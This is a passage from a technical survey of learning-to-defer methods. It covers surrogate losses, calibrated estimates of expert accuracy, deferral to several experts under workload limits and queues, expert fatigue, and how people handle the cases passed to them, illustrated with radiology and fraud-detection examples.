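Suppose an X-ray has a 70% chance of being abnormal and a 30% chance of being normal, and the radiologist is right on such images 80% of the time. The best shares are 0.7/1.8 = 0.389 for abnormal, 0.3/1.8 = 0.167 for normal and 0.8/1.8 = 0.444 for deferral. Deferral correctly has the largest share, because the radiologist is right 80% of the time and a prediction of "abnormal" would be right only 70% of the time.

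Dividing everything by $1+q$ does not change the order, so the minimiser of this surrogate always follows the deferral rule from the previous section. A surrogate is consistent if any function that minimises it, among all possible functions, also minimises the original loss. *Consistent Estimators* gave the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two labels.

However, real models cannot represent all possible functions. The paper also describes a version of the loss that multiplies the first term by a weight $\alpha$ whenever the expert is right, so that the network can neglect those cases. This loss is consistent only if $\alpha = 1$. Yet in 200 simulated tasks with linear models, $\alpha = 0$ gave an accuracy 6.4 points higher on average than separate training, while $\alpha = 1$ only matched it. The linear models could not both fit the true labels and adapt to the expert.

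### Estimates above 100%

The extra-label loss also gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy. Since $s_\perp = q/(1+q)$, the developer can recover it as

$$q = \frac{s_\perp}{1-s_\perp}.$$

For the X-ray above, this is 0.444/0.556, or 80%. But if an overconfident network gives deferral a share of 0.6, the formula returns 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, an accuracy of 150%. Deferral's share should be at most one half, the value for a perfect expert, but softmax doesn't enforce this limit.

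The estimated probability that the expert is right is often above 1. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on half the labels and 20% on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of test images. The system may still defer the right cases, because a larger share still favours deferral. But a hospital that wants to weigh the radiologist's accuracy against the cost of asking needs a valid probability, and capping the estimate at 1 would treat the radiologist as never wrong on those images.

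Verma and Nalisnick replace softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no questions: is this label the true one, and is the expert right? Each raw score $z$ becomes a probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which cannot exceed 1. With $\varphi(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, the one-vs-all loss is

$$\varphi(z_y) + \sum_{k\neq y}\varphi(-z_k) + \begin{cases}\varphi(z_\perp) & \text{if the expert is right,}\\ \varphi(-z_\perp) & \text{if the expert is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

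The best outputs for the X-ray are now 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. This loss is consistent too. In the CIFAR-10 test, it reduced the calibration error of the expert's estimated accuracy from 7.6% (with the old estimates capped at 1) to 3.0%.

The one-vs-all loss does not require exactly one label to be true, so its label probabilities need not add up to 1. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the impossible estimates affect every loss of the extra-label form that treats deferral exactly like the other labels, and shows that softmax is not the cause. Deferral differs from the other labels because the true label probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1.

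Their asymmetric softmax applies ordinary softmax to the $K$ labels and estimates the expert's accuracy as

$$\hat q = \frac{e^{z_\perp}}{e^{z_\perp} + \sum_{k} e^{z_k} - \max_k e^{z_k}}.$$

If the exponentials of the raw scores are 7 for abnormal, 3 for normal and 12 for deferral, the label probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert's estimated accuracy is $\hat q$ = 12/(12 + 3) = 0.8. The denominator omits the largest label exponential so that $\hat q$ is above the highest label probability exactly when deferral has the highest raw score. Training adds the ordinary loss for the true label to a yes-or-no loss for whether the expert was right.

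Cao and colleagues tested the losses on offensive tweets and on distorted photographs from ImageNet-16H, using experts based on real people's answers. The last column gives the error rate when the system may defer at most 10% of cases.

| Data | Loss | Error | Coverage | Calibration error, expert's accuracy | Error with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Extra label | 8.7% | 70% | 4.0% | 25.5% |
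| Tweets | One-vs-all | 9.6% | 77% | 1.7% | 16.5% |
| Tweets | Asymmetric softmax | 8.1% | 82% | 1.5% | 15.1% |
| Photographs | Extra label | 15.1% | 26% | 22.9% | 68.6% |
| Photographs | One-vs-all | 14.2% | 22% | 11.6% | 71.1% |
| Photographs | Asymmetric softmax | 12.6% | 39% | 8.1% | 57.8% |

The asymmetric softmax had the lowest error and deferred least on both datasets. But all three systems deferred most of the photographs to the expert, and their classifiers labelled those photographs poorly when they could not defer them. When the limit on deferral forced the systems to label 90% of the photographs themselves, even the best one was wrong more often than right. A hospital that might be short of radiologists should measure a system's error at the amount of deferral its radiologists can handle.

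Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that the asymmetric softmax still links the two tasks, since the label scores also appear in the expert's estimate. They use ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for the expert. The best outputs are again 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Joint training now affects the classifier only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share. If they share none, the method amounts to training a classifier and a model of the expert separately and comparing their estimates, much as Raghu and colleagues did in 2019.

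### When asking has a cost

The extra-label loss can include a penalty for asking the expert, but this can weaken the classifier by giving training weight to wrong labels. Each option's weight is the highest penalty of any option minus its own. Suppose there are ten labels, the penalty for asking is 0.1, and the expert is wrong on a training case. The penalties are then 0 for the true label, 1 for each wrong label and 1.1 for deferral, so the weights are 1.1, 0.1 and 0. The nine wrong labels have a combined weight of 0.9, so the training target for the true label is only 1.1/2.0, or 55%. With 100 labels, it would be 10%.

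The true label still has the highest target, so the loss remains consistent. But the signal is much weaker, and a network with limited data may fit even its training cases poorly. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) identified this underfitting when deferral is costly. With one expert, it occurs only under extra conditions such as this cost. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) shows that it is inherent in the usual losses for several experts.

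As a remedy, Narasimhan and colleagues propose first training the classifier in the ordinary way. A second model then learns to defer when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the cost of using the expert. The cost cannot weaken the classifier, which is already trained by then.

If there is no penalty for asking the expert, this second step is ordinary classification with two labels. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) points out that the choice between the classifier and the expert makes no difference when both are right or both are wrong, so the rejector needs to learn only from cases where exactly one of them is right. If the errors in the running example are independent, that leaves about 149 of the 1,000 X-rays. A hospital with the radiologist's answers for one image in twenty would have about seven useful examples.

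If asking the expert carries a penalty, the remaining cases matter too, because deferring them is wasteful. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that a post-hoc rule may amount to an ordinary threshold on the first model's confidence if the second decision-maker's results are hard to predict.

### When the model is too simple

Consistency guarantees nothing for the one-cut-off classifier at the start of this section. Mozannar and colleagues therefore require a surrogate to have a different property, realizable consistency. If the chosen type of model contains a classifier and a rejector that together make no errors, minimising the surrogate must find such a pair.

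The extra-label loss fails this test because it never stops training the classifier on cases the expert can handle. When the expert is right, the loss is $-\log s_y - \log s_\perp$. This is lowest when both shares are one half, so it never falls below 1.39, however confidently the system defers. Mozannar and colleagues replace it with

$$-2\log\bigl(s_y + \mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]\,s_\perp\bigr).$$

If the expert is right and deferral has a share of 1, the loss is zero, and the network can ignore the true label. If the expert is wrong, the network still has to learn that label. The loss is not convex, so training could in principle stop at a poor solution, although in simulated linear tasks it found error-free pairs of classifier and deferral rule. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues could not prove or disprove that the loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense.

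A classifier trained this way can be very inaccurate on the cases it leaves to the expert. The practical version therefore adds some of the ordinary loss for the true label on every case. The guarantee no longer holds for this version, and the developer then adjusts the deferral threshold on held-out data.

The same paper offers an exact method for linear models and small datasets. The method represents each training case by two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the classifier is wrong and one for whether the system defers. It then solves an optimisation problem, called a mixed-integer program, to find the linear classifier and rejector with the fewest total errors. The developer can also require that the system defer no more than a chosen share of cases, or that error rates be equal between groups.

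In a simulated task with 1,000 cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best older method 21.4%. The exact method becomes slow on large datasets, and with few cases it can fit the training data too closely.

### Adding a rule to a finished classifier

If the radiologist leaves, a jointly trained system may need complete retraining, which can be too expensive when the classifier is a large pretrained model. A post-hoc rule requires only a new rejector.

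*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that works at different rates of deferral without retraining. It uses two reweighted versions of the same data. The first gives each case the weight $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$, where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, so cases the classifier gets right count for more. The second uses the expert's loss instead. A small network learns to tell the two versions apart, and the system defers cases that look more typical of the second.

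With errors counted as 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. In group B of the running example, the average weight is 0.83 for the classifier and 0.91 for the radiologist, so the ratio of the classifier's weight to the radiologist's is 0.91. The ratio is 1.03 in group A and 1.07 in group C. A threshold of 1 therefore defers only group B, and raising it to 1.05 would also defer group A.

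On clean image data, this rule and the other post-hoc methods performed similarly. They differed more when the researchers corrupted labels, made some classes rare or used a specialist as the second model. In those tests, the density-ratio rule came first or second. Predicting the difference between the two models' correctness often worked well too, but failed badly in one specialist test. A plain confidence threshold did very badly in another specialist test.

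All the "experts" in these tests were neural networks, usually larger than the first model. The main experiments didn't include joint training, so they are more useful for choosing a post-hoc rule than for deciding whether to train jointly.

### Results with people's answers

*Consistent Estimators* compared joint and separate training on CIFAR-10H, with the expert's answers drawn from those of real people. The expert was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training reached 96.3%, while a separately trained classifier and error model reached 95.1%, slightly worse than the expert alone. The paper did not report results for a plain confidence threshold on this test.

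Mozannar and colleagues did include one in their benchmark, which has nine tasks with human answers: predicting reoffending, CIFAR-10H, offensive tweets, ImageNet-16H at four levels of distortion, and two findings on chest X-rays. The table compares each method's accuracy with that of the threshold, in percentage points.

| Method | Tasks on which it beat the threshold | Average difference | Best | Worst |
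|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable surrogate | 4 of 9 | −0.1 | +1.4 | −1.0 |
| Separate error models | 3 of 9 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| One-vs-all | 3 of 9 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −2.4 |
| Extra label | 1 of 9 | −1.1 | +0.9 | −4.9 |
| Differentiable triage | 1 of 9 | −2.6 | +0.6 | −10.1 |

No method beat the threshold on most tasks or on average. The largest gain, 1.4 points, was on chest X-rays with airspace opacity, where the realizable surrogate reached 91.3% and the threshold 89.9%. Differentiable triage was at a disadvantage because it was designed for experts whose answer probabilities are known, and the benchmark supplied only single answers.

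Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Each ImageNet-16H test used about 240 photographs, so one photograph changes the score by 0.4 points, and the four distortion levels are hardly independent tasks. For the tweets and X-rays, the benchmark drew the expert's answer from the same annotators whose consensus set the true label, which probably overstated the expert's accuracy.

Joint training does not clearly beat separate training here either. The realizable surrogate was more accurate than the separate error models on six of the nine tasks, but its average advantage over all nine was only 0.3 points. The extra-label loss was more accurate than the separate models on only two. On these data, a threshold would have been a better starting point than separate error models, which Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying first.

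The results are very different when the expert's strengths are easy to recognise. In the same benchmark, a simulated expert was perfect on five of CIFAR-10's labels and guessed on the others. The three surrogates reached 78.5% to 79.5%, compared with 74.7% for the threshold. Real people's accuracy probably varies less sharply, and often drops on the same cases as the classifier's.

Even when the difference is sharp, a better deferral rule may improve accuracy only slightly. In the running example, a perfect deferral rule is only half a percentage point more accurate than a confidence threshold that defers both B and C, although the perfect rule sends the radiologist 200 images instead of 300.

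## Deferring to several experts with limited time

A hospital with several radiologists also has to choose who reads each deferred image. If $q_j(x)$ is radiologist $j$'s chance of being right on case $x$, the best policy compares the classifier's highest probability with every $q_j(x)$ and uses the classifier or radiologist with the largest value. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 70% chance of being abnormal, and three radiologists are right on such images 60%, 80% and 85% of the time. The third radiologist should read it. If the radiologists' time differs in cost, the system first subtracts each one's cost from $q_j(x)$.

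Adding a radiologist to the team can never make this policy worse, because the system can ignore the added radiologist. Extra experts can still do harm during training.

### An extra label for every expert

The extra-label loss from the previous section extends easily to several experts. The network gets one deferral label per expert, and training rewards the true label and every expert who was right:

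$$-\log s_y - \sum_{j:\,h_j(x)=y} \log s_{\perp_j}.$$

The best shares are then

$$s_k = \frac{p_k}{1+\sum_i q_i}, \qquad s_{\perp_j} = \frac{q_j}{1+\sum_i q_i}.$$

The table shows these targets for an image with a 70% chance of being abnormal and identical radiologists who are each right 80% of the time.

| Radiologists | Abnormal | Normal | Each radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.167 | 0.444 |
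| 3 | 0.206 | 0.088 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.033 | 0.089 |

Deferring is the best decision in every row, and it doesn't matter which radiologist gets the case. But the gap between "abnormal" and "normal" shrinks from 0.222 to 0.118 and then 0.044. This can cause the same underfitting as a cost for asking a single expert. *When More Experts Hurt* tested this with simulated specialists in different dog breeds. Increasing the number of specialists from four to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%.

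The one-vs-all loss did even worse, with an increase from 45.8% to 66.6%. Its best outputs stay at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 however many experts there are, so shrinking targets are probably not the whole explanation. Each expert also adds a term to the loss, so the true label accounts for a smaller share of the total.

Montreuil and colleagues point out another fault of the extra-label loss. An image's total weight in training is one plus the number of experts who read it correctly. Images that are easy for the experts therefore influence training the most, although the hospital most needs the classifier for images the experts misread.

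### Rewarding only one expert

*When More Experts Hurt* proposes a loss called PiCCE, which rewards the true label and, among the experts who were right, only the one with the highest current score. If the three identical radiologists make independent errors, PiCCE raises the target for "abnormal" from 0.206 to 0.351. With 20 dog specialists, its error rate was 41.3%. On MiceBone, an image dataset labelled by real experts, going from two experts to eight lowered the error rate from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE but raised it from 15.2% to 16.7% with the extra-label loss.

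PiCCE's weakness is that it can reward a specialist too rarely. Suppose a generalist is right on 80% of images of a rare disease and a specialist on 95%, with independent errors. If the generalist has the higher score early in training, PiCCE rewards the generalist on 80% of these images and the specialist only on the 19% (0.20 × 0.95) where the generalist is wrong and the specialist is right. On all the others, training lowers the specialist's score, even when the specialist is right, so the generalist stays ahead.

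If the specialist had started ahead, the rewards would have been 95% and 4%, and the loss would have been lower. *When More Experts Hurt* proves that a model with the lowest possible loss chooses the best expert, provided that this expert adds more than any other to the chance that somebody is right. But training moves in small steps and can settle on the worse solution. Montreuil and colleagues simulated a rare specialist, and PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that both experts got right.

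The simplest loss in the family proposed by Mao and colleagues is 1 minus the combined share of the true label and all the experts who were right. Even with several experts, it has the realizable consistency that the extra-label loss lacks. Their proof excludes logarithmic losses when there is more than one expert.

However, this loss doesn't rank the experts who were right on a case. Its training signal is also weak when the network is badly wrong. If the acceptable options have a combined share of $S$, the total pull towards them is $S(1-S)$, which is close to zero when $S$ is small. When Montreuil and colleagues trained a network with this loss on CIFAR-10, the classifier was right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. The guarantee describes the minimum of the loss, which training may never reach.

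### Separate outputs for labels and experts

The separate outputs that Montreuil and colleagues propose avoid these faults, with one yes-or-no output for each of the $J$ experts. With $p_y$ for the true label's probability, $u_j$ for expert $j$'s estimated chance of being right, and $t_j$ equal to 1 if that expert was right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$-\log p_y - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl[t_j \log u_j + (1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\bigr].$$

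The best outputs for the example image do not depend on the number of radiologists. Training raises the score of every expert who was right, regardless of the other experts' scores. Dividing by $J$ keeps the experts' combined weight constant, so adding exact copies of them changes nothing.

The researchers compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped.

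| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| No deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Extra labels | 81.5% | 71.2% | 87.2% |
| Mao and colleagues' linear loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% |

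Only the system with separate outputs beat a classifier that never deferred, by about one point. The asymmetric softmax performed worse because its estimates for the experts depend on the label scores, so errors in all 32 estimates can degrade the classifier.

The differences were much smaller with real people's answers. On CIFAR-10H with 20 answers per image, separate outputs reached 96.2% and the extra-label loss 95.6%. Each "expert" in that test was a position in a list of answers, filled by different people for different images, so there were few personal strengths to learn. In another test, where five models served as experts for predicting forest types, the system was right 93.4% of the time and its own classifier 94.1%, so the system would have done better without deferring.

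Joint training again added little. On small pictures of clothing, with one network for the labels and another for the experts, training the two together or one after the other gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. Using a shared network instead added about 0.4 points. A hospital could therefore keep its classifier and fit a new model of the experts when an expert joins or leaves.

An expert's accuracy may also depend on the information the hospital provides. Suppose radiologist 1 is wrong on 10% of some images and radiologist 2 on 15%, but an extra scan lowers radiologist 2's error rate to 5%. If the scan costs as much as 0.03 errors, the best choice is radiologist 2 with the scan, at a total cost of 0.08 compared with 0.10 for radiologist 1. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying one loss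 for choosing the expert by another for choosing the information can fail. An expensive source of information that nobody would use can make the best expert look worse. Estimating the cost of every pair of expert and source avoids this.

### Dividing a day's work

If one radiologist is the best reader of every image, the rule so far sends every image to that radiologist. With a daily limit, the system can no longer decide each case separately, because an image given to one radiologist takes up time that another image may need. Suppose each of two radiologists can read one more image today. The table gives each party's chance of being right.

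| Image | Classifier | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A system that assigns the images in order gives image 1 to radiologist 1, which leaves at best a 60% chance of a correct answer on image 2. The expected number of correct answers is then 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.98 = 2.53. Giving image 1 to radiologist 2 and image 2 to radiologist 1 raises this to 2.78.

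In general, let $r_{ij}$ be the chance that decision-maker $j$ is right on case $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ gets the case and 0 otherwise. If expert $j$ has time for $H_j$ cases, the system should

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}A_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every case}, \quad \sum_i A_{ij} \le H_j \text{ for every expert}.$$

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem separately for each batch of cases. The limits enter only at this step, so if a radiologist is ill, the hospital can set $H_j$ to zero without retraining anything. A fixed penalty for using each expert would limit their work on average but could not follow a rota. Each batch should cover one working day, because a monthly limit would allow a radiologist to receive a month's images at once. The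 researchers used a general-purpose solver and found no significant gain from running it for more than 60 seconds. This basic version is a classical transportation problem, for which fast exact algorithms exist.

The DeCCaF method uses one model for the whole team to estimate how likely each expert is to be right. The model takes the expert's identity as an input, so it can learn from cases that only one person has read. The task is detecting bank fraud, where errors have unequal costs. In the main setting, missing a fraudulent account application costs 1 and declining a genuine one costs 0.057, so one missed fraud costs as much as about 18 false alarms.

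DeCCaF weights the training cases by these costs. This leads to the right choice between decision-makers on any single case, but it can produce poor assignments across cases when analysts' time is short. The sum counts a ten-point improvement in the weighted probability of a right answer equally on every application, although the improvement is worth far more on one that is probably fraudulent than on one that is almost certainly genuine. A developer can avoid this problem by replacing $r_{ij}$ with the expected cost of each assignment and minimising the total.

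### Testing with simulated fraud analysts

Real data for testing such systems are rare. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) knew of only two suitable public datasets with real people's answers, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets, of which each annotator labelled 87 on average. For *FiFAR*, they therefore simulated 50 fraud analysts and applied them to a synthetic dataset of a million bank-account applications. Some analysts wrongly decline older customers more often, some rely heavily on the classifier's score, and some consider only a few features. The dataset also limits each analyst's workload in each batch, includes absences, and defines 300 test scenarios.

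The DeCCaF experiments used teams of nine such analysts. A model first flagged suspicious applications, and the nine analysts and a second classifier each decided about a tenth of those. The training data had 2,900 past decisions per analyst. The table gives the cost per 100 flagged applications in the main setting, when the first model flags 5% or 15% of genuine applications.

| Policy | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
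|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| One-vs-all | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Across six combinations of costs and flagging rates, DeCCaF reduced the cost by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of them, and the sixth was inconclusive. Alves and colleagues conclude that modelling the analysts together helps. But some of the gain may come from DeCCaF's better method of assigning cases. The one-vs-all system gave each case to the best analyst for it, or to the next best when that analyst was full, much like the system that took the X-rays in order.

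In the two settings where false alarms were penalized least, neither method predicted the analysts' errors better than guessing. Any gain in those settings must come from something else, such as better selection of the cases given to the classifier.

A system like this also distorts the analysts' records. The best analyst may get the hardest cases and so appear less accurate than weaker colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest sometimes giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison.

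### When cases wait in a queue

An assignment step needs the whole batch at once, but in an emergency department the images arrive one at a time, and each one sent to a busy radiologist delays those behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this problem for a language model whose uncertain answers go to a queue for expert review. The cost in each round is

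$$c_{\text{hold}}\,B + c_{\text{exp}}\,A + c_e\,(1-A)(1-Y),$$

where $B$ is the number of cases waiting, $A$ is 1 if the system defers the new case, and $Y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right. The constants are the costs of keeping a case waiting for one round, of a review and of a wrong answer. The best policy defers when the model's chance of being right is below

$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e},$$

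where $M(b)$ is the full cost of adding a case to a queue of length $b$, including the extra waiting it causes.

In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finished a case in 35% of rounds. These values give the following thresholds for the last case of the day.

| Cases already waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
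| Defer if the model's chance is below | 69% | 61% | 52% | 35% | 9% |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth reviewing if at most one case is waiting. With two or more waiting, the system should use the answer without review. This calculation assumes that experts are always right, but the radiologist in the running example is right on only 55% of the images in group C. Sending those images to the radiologist would not be worthwhile even with an empty queue.

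The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It can check an answer only by deferring the case and waiting for an expert to review it. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to be favourable, a system that relies on the average so far may stop deferring such cases and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues instead use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero to encourage early reviews and rises as evidence accumulates.

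They tested this on mathematical and medical questions, using the agreement among 20 answers as the confidence score. On the medical questions, two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. Compared with the best policy, a system that treated the agreement as the true chance of being right had an excess cost 20 to 65 times that of the best version of their method. On mathematics, where agreement was more informative, treating it this way worked about as well as the basic version of their method.

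### Experts whose accuracy changes

Limits and queues control how much experts read, but experts' accuracy may also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they called healthy, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A deferral rule fitted to the average of these two figures would send the radiologists too few cases early on and too many later.

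Mou and colleagues add memory to the rejector with a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives each new case together with the outcome of the last case deferred to the expert. If the expert has started to make mistakes, the system can keep more cases for the classifier. A simpler version has no memory and learns a separate deferral output for each position in the working session.

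The main tests used simulated experts, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 followed the curves of three real annotators. In those CIFAR-10 tests, the recurrent version was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary deferral system. When the researchers replayed each annotator's 200 real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

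On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers based the pattern of fatigue on a study of radiology residents but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The simulated experts were also equally accurate on easy and hard cases at any moment, so gains with working radiologists may well be smaller.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the day. On CIFAR-10, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, and the simpler version did about as well as the recurrent one. A hospital could probably get much of the benefit by giving the rejector data on how long the radiologist has been working. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But a system that has almost stopped deferring gets little feedback, so it may not detect that the expert has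 recovered. Records of recent mistakes could also be used to monitor staff, and the researchers advise using them only for deferral.

In these simulations, the expert tires at the same rate however many cases the system defers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead makes the expert's accuracy depend on the number of cases already handled. Because each deferral then affects the expert's later answers, the system has to plan ahead. The method trains it by reinforcement learning, with a limit on deferral. Such a system could save a radiologist's best hours for the images where they help most. But it has to assume a particular form of fatigue, while the recurrent network can follow any pattern of change.

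*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* allows the team to change from case to case and does not assume a daily pattern. Before each case, the system receives a list of the available experts, then either defers to one of them or chooses a label itself. Its random choices let it detect when an expert has improved. Under certain conditions on the loss and the data, the paper proves that the system's total loss over $T$ cases exceeds that of the best fixed linear rule by an amount that grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average excess loss per case therefore halves only when the number of cases grows eightfold, which is slow when a radiologist's accuracy changes within a morning.

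In a test on 100,000 news articles, three simulated experts varied in availability while their areas of knowledge shifted, and they were usually right on the articles the system sent them. But the system also received feedback on whether its own answers were right. Hospitals rarely have such feedback for images that no radiologist has read, so the feedback in the queue model is more realistic.

A newly hired radiologist has no past readings. According to Mou and colleagues, *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with meta-learning, training the system on many different experts so that it can adapt quickly to one it has never seen. A hospital with only a few radiologists has little data to train such a system. The hospital could instead start by assuming that the newcomer matches the team's average accuracy in each group of images, then correct the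 estimate as readings with confirmed diagnoses come in.

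## How people decide the cases passed to them

A deferral rule depends on an estimate of the expert's accuracy, which usually comes from readings the expert made before the system existed. Most deferral methods assume that the expert will do equally well once the system starts choosing the cases. But the expert's accuracy may depend on fatigue, the message that comes with a deferred case, and the mix of cases in the queue. In the running example, deferring group B stops being worthwhile if the radiologist's accuracy on that group falls from 90% to below 80%.

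### What to tell people about a deferred case

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested four messages using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether an animal was present. Heat and wind often trigger these cameras, so about seven in ten photographs are empty. The system deferred the roughly 1% of photographs whose model scores fell in an uncertain range. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs the system kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

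The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each message. They chose the 80 so that the model was right on half. The last two figures in the table follow from averages over pairs of conditions.

| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
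| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred, without showing its prediction, raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, but the researchers did not record how long people took.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy because people anchored on it, moving their own answers towards it. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. The difference arises because the same photographs were hard for both people and the model. Without any message, people already agreed with about 70% of the model's right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, so a wrong prediction could change many more people's answers than a right one. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure.

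These two effects cancel out when the model is right on about 63% of the deferred cases. If radiologists reacted as these participants did, showing the prediction would help in group B, where the classifier is right 80% of the time, and do slight harm in group C, where it is right 60% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because both effects probably vary with the task and the reader.

The benefit of announcing a deferral may also be smaller in practice. Each participant saw all four messages in one session, and nobody told them that the model had deferred every photograph. They may have assumed that photographs without a deferral notice were easier and looked at them less carefully. In a real queue, every case would carry the notice, and people might stop paying attention to it. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew about the deferral,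 but their results otherwise differed from the participants' and from each other's. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other data.

### Hard cases or suitable cases

People's overall accuracy can be a misleading estimate of their accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers had earlier labelled a broad set of Serengeti photographs with 96.1% accuracy. They are not strictly comparable with the participants, but a developer who used that figure for the deferred photographs would have greatly overestimated the participants' accuracy.

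People can also do better on deferred cases than on ordinary ones if the system chooses cases that suit them. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) chose such cases with the method of Raghu and colleagues, which predicts both people's errors and the machine's. In an online experiment, 196 people each sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Two groups received photographs that the model had delegated, but only one of them knew this. The third group received photographs drawn at random from the whole test set.

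| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Delegated, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The model was right on 60% of the delegated photographs. People and the model together were right on 80.0% of the whole test set, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the model delegated about a sixth of the photographs.

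The higher accuracy doesn't show that delegation made anyone better at the task, because the groups saw different photographs. Hemmer and colleagues argue that delegation raised people's confidence in their ability, which improved their performance and satisfaction. But participants rated their confidence after finishing the photographs, so they may just have noticed that the task was going well.

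Knowing about the delegation made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the Serengeti result, because an experiment with roughly 65 people in each group could easily have missed an effect of three or four points. The photographs also suited the participants, so they may have had less to gain from a warning.

### When one class fills the queue

A deferral rule also changes how often each class appears among the cases people receive. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tests three rules: a confidence threshold, a comparison of the classifier's confidence with predicted human error, and the realizable surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues. The chest X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, which was present in 3.21% of the training data. At 90% coverage, the threshold deferred 48% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung, the comparison 46% and the surrogate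 38%.

This is not necessarily a fault, since a classifier that has seen few collapsed lungs may well need help with them. If 32 of 1,000 new X-rays showed a collapsed lung, the system would defer about 100 of the 1,000, including 12 to 15 of those 32. The radiologist would see the condition about four times as often as in ordinary work, but most of the deferred X-rays would still be free of it.

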